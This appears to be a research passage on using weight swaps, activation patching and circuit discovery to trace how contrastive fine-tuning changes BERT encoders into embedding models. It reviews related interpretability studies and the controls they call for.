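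Restoring component $c$ to its base weights in the fine-tuned model gives the loss, and inserting the fine-tuned $c$ into the base model gives the gain. One could start with whole layers and then test each of BERT-base's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately. The embedding table, normalisation weights and shared biases also change during fine-tuning, so they need to count as components too. Both models must use the same pooling rule. An extra layer on top of the CLS vector would have no counterpart in the base model, so it is simplest to choose a fine-tuned model without one.

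Base BERT's vectors all point in similar directions, so its two similarities might be 0.95 and 0.93, a margin of only 0.02. A component that only spread the vectors out could raise the margin a lot without changing which sentence is closer. A second score, the share of triples in which the paraphrase has a higher similarity than the distractor, would show whether the hybrid has become more accurate.

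### Components that matter only together

In an invented example with five components, the margin is 0.05 in the base model and 0.45 in the fine-tuned model. Giving P its fine-tuned weights adds 0.10. Q and R together add 0.20, but only if both have their fine-tuned weights. Giving either S or T its fine-tuned weights adds 0.10, and changing both adds no more than changing one.

| Component | Margin after restoring it | Loss | Margin after inserting it | Gain |
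|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| R | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| S | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

For example, Q might write information about the instrument into the residual stream, and R might carry it to the CLS position. Inserting either one alone does not raise the margin, but inserting both raises it to 0.25. S and T appear unimportant if one only restores weights, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. The five losses add up to 0.50, which is more than the whole improvement of 0.40, and the gains add up to only 0.30. Neither column therefore divides the improvement correctly among the components.

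Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements ADDER (P), AND (Q and R) and OR (S and T) gates. They prove that patching between inputs has the same limitations, since removing components can miss members of an OR gate and inserting them can miss members of an AND gate. A study that reports only losses or only gains will therefore miss some components.

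Testing components in pairs would reveal Q and R directly. The 156 heads and feed-forward blocks form 12,090 pairs. At the encoding speed Reimers and Gurevych reported, each hybrid would take about 1.5 seconds to encode 1,000 triples, so testing all the pairs would take about five hours.

Finding larger groups of components to patch requires a search. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a greedy search for attention heads that could repair a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The search selected 17 heads from 1,008 candidate units. When the original model's activations were patched into the fine-tuned model at those heads, 27 of 36 held-out answers were safe, compared with 3 without patching and 30 for the original model.

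### Swapping weights or activations

That search swapped activations, which is a different test from swapping weights. Let $F_c$ be what a component computes with its base weights and $F'_c$ what it computes with its fine-tuned weights. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the inputs that reach it in the base and fine-tuned models. There are four possible outputs:

| | Base input $h$ | Fine-tuned input $h'$ |
|---|---|---|
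| **Base weights** | $F_c(h)$: the base model | $F_c(h')$: old weights restored in the fine-tuned model |
| **Fine-tuned weights** | $F'_c(h)$: new weights inserted into the base model | $F'_c(h')$: the fine-tuned model |

Pasting the component's fine-tuned activation into the base model supplies $F'_c(h')$, which includes the effects of every change earlier in the network. If fine-tuning didn't change a late head's weights but made earlier layers represent "guitar" more strongly, swapping the head's weights would have no effect, while pasting its activation could raise the margin a lot.

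One can separate the two causes by also pasting $F_c(h')$, the old head's output on the new input, into the base model. If this patch helps as much as pasting $F'_c(h')$, the head's weights did not need to change, which would be good evidence of reuse.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swapped weights instead of activations because patching an activation overwrites whatever earlier layers put there, which makes it unclear whether the component extracted the information or only passed it on. They fine-tuned four decoders on invented facts about films, then used the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the learned facts, while using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. For some models and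 sentences, one of the two places was enough.

In a CLS-pooled encoder, this method could test whether fine-tuning mainly changed how the CLS position collects information or the information available to it at the word positions. One hybrid would use fine-tuned weights only at the CLS position, and another would use them only at the word positions. In each layer, the CLS position would compute its query with one checkpoint's weights, and the word positions would compute their keys and values with the other's.

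Swaps can also be much smaller than a head. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) swapped individual weights in RoBERTa-base, an encoder, after fine-tuning it on 13 classification tasks. For each task, they searched for a small set of fine-tuned weights that would reproduce the fine-tuned model's performance when placed in the base model. Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. At this size, the sets found by the search worked much better than sets of the weights that had moved furthest during training, which is another reason not to judge a weight's importance by how far it moved.

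The result may not carry over to embedding models, because it depended on the optimiser. Sets this small worked after training with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, a variant of Adam common in contrastive fine-tuning, they worked only when training also penalised weight movement. The search also used labelled examples, so it might have learned part of the task by choosing helpful weights. Running the same search on random weight changes of equal size would measure how much of the task it can learn this way.

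### Finding circuits for two tasks

Swapping components between the two models shows where the changes matter, but not how the components connect or what they did before fine-tuning. To learn that, one could find a circuit for masked-word prediction and another for sentence similarity in each model, then compare the four circuits.

The units of comparison are edges. An edge $u \to v$ carries the output of one component into the input of a later one. If a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, BERT-base has about 32,500 edges, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes edge attribution patching, which approximates all these effects with a small, fixed number of runs. It needs a clean text and a corrupted one that changes the answer. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted texts, the estimated effect of corrupting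 the edge is

$$\hat e_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v}\, m$$

where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$. If corruption changes $u$'s output by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (−1.5, 1.0), the estimated effect is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest effects. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) ranks them by absolute value, so that the circuit also includes edges that harm performance.

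A gradient at a single point can be misleading. Cosine similarity, for example, is almost flat when two vectors nearly coincide, so an important edge might get a score close to zero. A variant called EAP-IG therefore applies integrated gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean activations. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five points along this path.

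Researchers developed these methods mostly on decoders that predict one word at the end of a prompt. A bidirectional encoder requires several adjustments.

The word-prediction and similarity tasks should use the same texts, or differences between their circuits might reflect the texts. The clean text could be "a man is playing the guitar" with "guitar" masked, and the corrupted text "a man is driving the truck" with "truck" masked. The mask stays in the same place, and only the context changes. For word prediction, the score is how much higher the model scores "guitar" than "truck" at the mask. For similarity, it is the text's similarity to "someone is performing music" minus its similarity to "someone is behind the wheel", with the vectors for those two sentences held fixed. The similarity test should also use the unmasked sentences.

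Under mean pooling, every position affects the score, so an edge has a separate effect at each token. These effects can cancel when added, which hides the edge, for example if it contributes +0.2 at "playing" and −0.2 at "guitar". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps positions separate and scores the attention between them. It estimates how a head's output at one position changes when the query there, or a key or value at another position, is replaced with its corrupted version. The method is for decoders, and an encoder has more pairs of positions to score because its tokens also attend to later tokens. Seven tokens have 49 pairs in an encoder, counting each token with itself, instead of 28.

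The formula assumes that a change in $u$'s output reaches $v$ unaltered, but BERT's normalisation rescales the change on the way. To correct for this, one could apply the same rescaling to $z'_u - z_u$, with the scale factors fixed at their clean values.

Once there is a candidate circuit, one can test it by giving every edge outside it the corrupted activation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the score

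$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the margin is 0.40 on the clean text, −0.30 on the corrupted text and 0.26 with only the circuit intact, then $F$ is 0.8.

### Do current tools support encoders?

CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, does not appear to support BERT-type encoders without extra work. It includes 13 methods for finding circuits, but its paper describes decoder-only transformers. The six best-tested methods have been run on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which are all decoders.

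Parts of the toolkit would still be useful. Users can supply their own data and scoring function, so they should be able to use a similarity margin as the score. The toolkit can also discard text pairs with different token counts, which matters because attribution patching compares activations position by position. Adapting it to bidirectional attention and BERT's normalisation would require new code.

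MechIR, the package for patching search models, already works with BERT-base and is probably a better starting point. Swapping weights needs no special toolkit, since it only involves copying matrices from one saved model to another.

### What would count as reuse or overwriting?

Together, the swaps and the four circuits could distinguish four outcomes for a component or group of components. Word prediction in the fine-tuned model needs a retrained MLM head here, in case fine-tuning changed the output format.

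| Outcome | Role in word prediction | Role in similarity after fine-tuning | Effect of restoring the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Important before and after | Important | Similarity hardly falls |
| Overwriting | Important before, not after | Often important | Word prediction improves, and similarity may fall |
| Dormant old circuit | Important before, still works on masked text | Unimportant | Similarity hardly changes |
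| New circuit | Unimportant before | Important | Similarity falls |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the component matters for similarity, so telling them apart requires removing the component. Restoring its old weights is not enough, because if fine-tuning barely changed the component, restoring them will cause little loss however important it is.

The last row is the hardest to establish. A head with no effect on word prediction or similarity in the base model might have had another function, such as tracking sentence boundaries, which fine-tuning overwrote. Calling a circuit new therefore requires tests on more than two tasks. Many components probably won't fit neatly into one row. For example, if a head's old weights provide half of its benefit, fine-tuning has strengthened an existing function.

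### What other kinds of fine-tuning did to circuits

Four studies offer different expectations. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a circuit that the base model already had. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes and asked what one of them contained. A circuit of 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66% when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

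| Model | Full accuracy | With the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Tuned on arithmetic, small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| Tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The circuit kept 88% to 97% of each model's accuracy. The two arithmetic models' own circuits were larger, with 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues also pasted activations from these models into Llama-7B. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. However, they left every feed-forward layer intact, so the result provides little evidence about changes in those layers.

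If embedding models behave the same way, the base encoder's similarity circuit should keep most of the fine-tuned model's margin, and fine-tuning should have added heads to that circuit.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, also found a circuit that existed before fine-tuning, but the weights of its main heads did not account for the change in behaviour. They studied why chat models switch from a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the key heads into the chat model barely affected its behaviour.

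They then compared two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made both more responsive to hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two stages moved the response to hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other stage's level. If an embedding model behaved the same way, swapping weights at the heads that build the text vector might reveal little, because training would have changed the layers that feed them.

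Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, instead emphasise new heads. They compared circuits in small Qwen models before and after training on worked-out reasoning. About two thirds of the heads in the original circuit stayed active, and many new heads joined them. Removing some of the new heads from a model with 1.5 billion weights lowered its score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. The test has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to one question. Removing some of the new heads from a model with 7 billion weights raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Heads that appeared during a separate run of supervised fine-tuning seem more important, since removing about ten of them often brought scores close to zero.

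Their method may also overcount the new heads. For each model, they used its own style of answer in the clean text and the other model's style in the corrupted text. The comparison changed the texts as well as the model, so some of the "new" heads may respond to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". An encoder study can avoid this by using the same clean and corrupted texts for both checkpoints.

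Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the overlap between a decoder's circuits before and after further training depended on the task. The training converted the decoders into models that fill in masked words using context from both sides. In each version, they selected the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, then measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two sets.

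For Qwen2.5 and its converted version, the overlap was 0.193 on the task of identifying which of two people in a story receives something, or about 320 shared edges out of 1,000. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target, the overlap was 0.008, or about 16 shared edges. The average depth of the important components on Countdown moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. A second pair of models showed a smaller difference between tasks, with overlaps of 0.088 and 0.032.

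Shared edges can be important even when they are few. On the first task, removing the shared edges cut the converted model's accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92%.

This study is relevant to contrastive fine-tuning because it involves the largest change of training objective of the four. But the conversion also let tokens attend to later words, which BERT could already do before fine-tuning. All four studies concern models that still output words after training. An embedding model has to produce one vector for a whole text, so its circuits could change more than these results suggest.

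### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Low overlap between two models' circuits does not prove that the models work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five decoders for one simple task, copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges, even when extracted under the same conditions, but circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

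An encoder study should therefore repeat each extraction and measure the overlap within one checkpoint before interpreting the overlap between two. If two runs on base BERT share only 30% of their edges, a 25% overlap with the fine-tuned model does not indicate a large change. The study should also run each circuit in the other checkpoint, keeping only the selected edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues instead kept all outgoing edges of the selected components, accuracy appeared up to 85 percentage points higher.

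Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two very different circuits in GPT-2 that can each identify who receives something in a story. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Each reached 100% accuracy with all other edges switched off. The search penalised overlap, so an ordinary search might not find circuits this different.

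Their controls also show that a circuit that works alone may not work alongside the rest of the network. When they removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing between two names, even though what remained included over 90% of the other circuit's edges. An encoder circuit that produces good similarities in isolation is therefore only a candidate for how the full model produces them.

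### Random seeds and mismatched parts

Some differences between checkpoints have nothing to do with learning to compare sentences. Fine-tuning the same base model several times with different random seeds would show which losses and gains recur. This matters most in the last layers, where attention differed between seeds even in ordinary fine-tuning. Another control is to train a copy of the base model on the same texts for equally long, but with masked-word prediction. Components that change in the same way in this copy probably changed because of the texts or the extra training, not the contrastive loss.

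Hybrids also create inputs that don't normally occur in either model. If a fine-tuned layer 12 receives the base model's layer 11 output, it may perform badly because the two never trained together, even if layer 12 contains the function of interest. Prakash and colleagues found that activations from fine-tuned models worked well in the base model, but all their models still predicted the next word. An encoder whose output vectors have changed direction and length might be less compatible with its base model.

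To estimate this effect, one could replace a component in one embedding model with the same component from another that differs only in its random seed. Both models learned the same task, so any drop in the margin would come from a mismatch between parts. If restoring the base weights causes a drop of the same size, that drop is not evidence that the component learned anything specific to embedding.

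Random swaps are also a useful control, but they can include relevant parts by accident. In one of Gupta and colleagues' models, some random sets of six layers moved the response as much as the layers under study, but those sets included layer 17, which contains one of the circuit's main heads. In new tests that excluded the circuit's known layers, all 20 random sets for each model moved the response by less than 30%.
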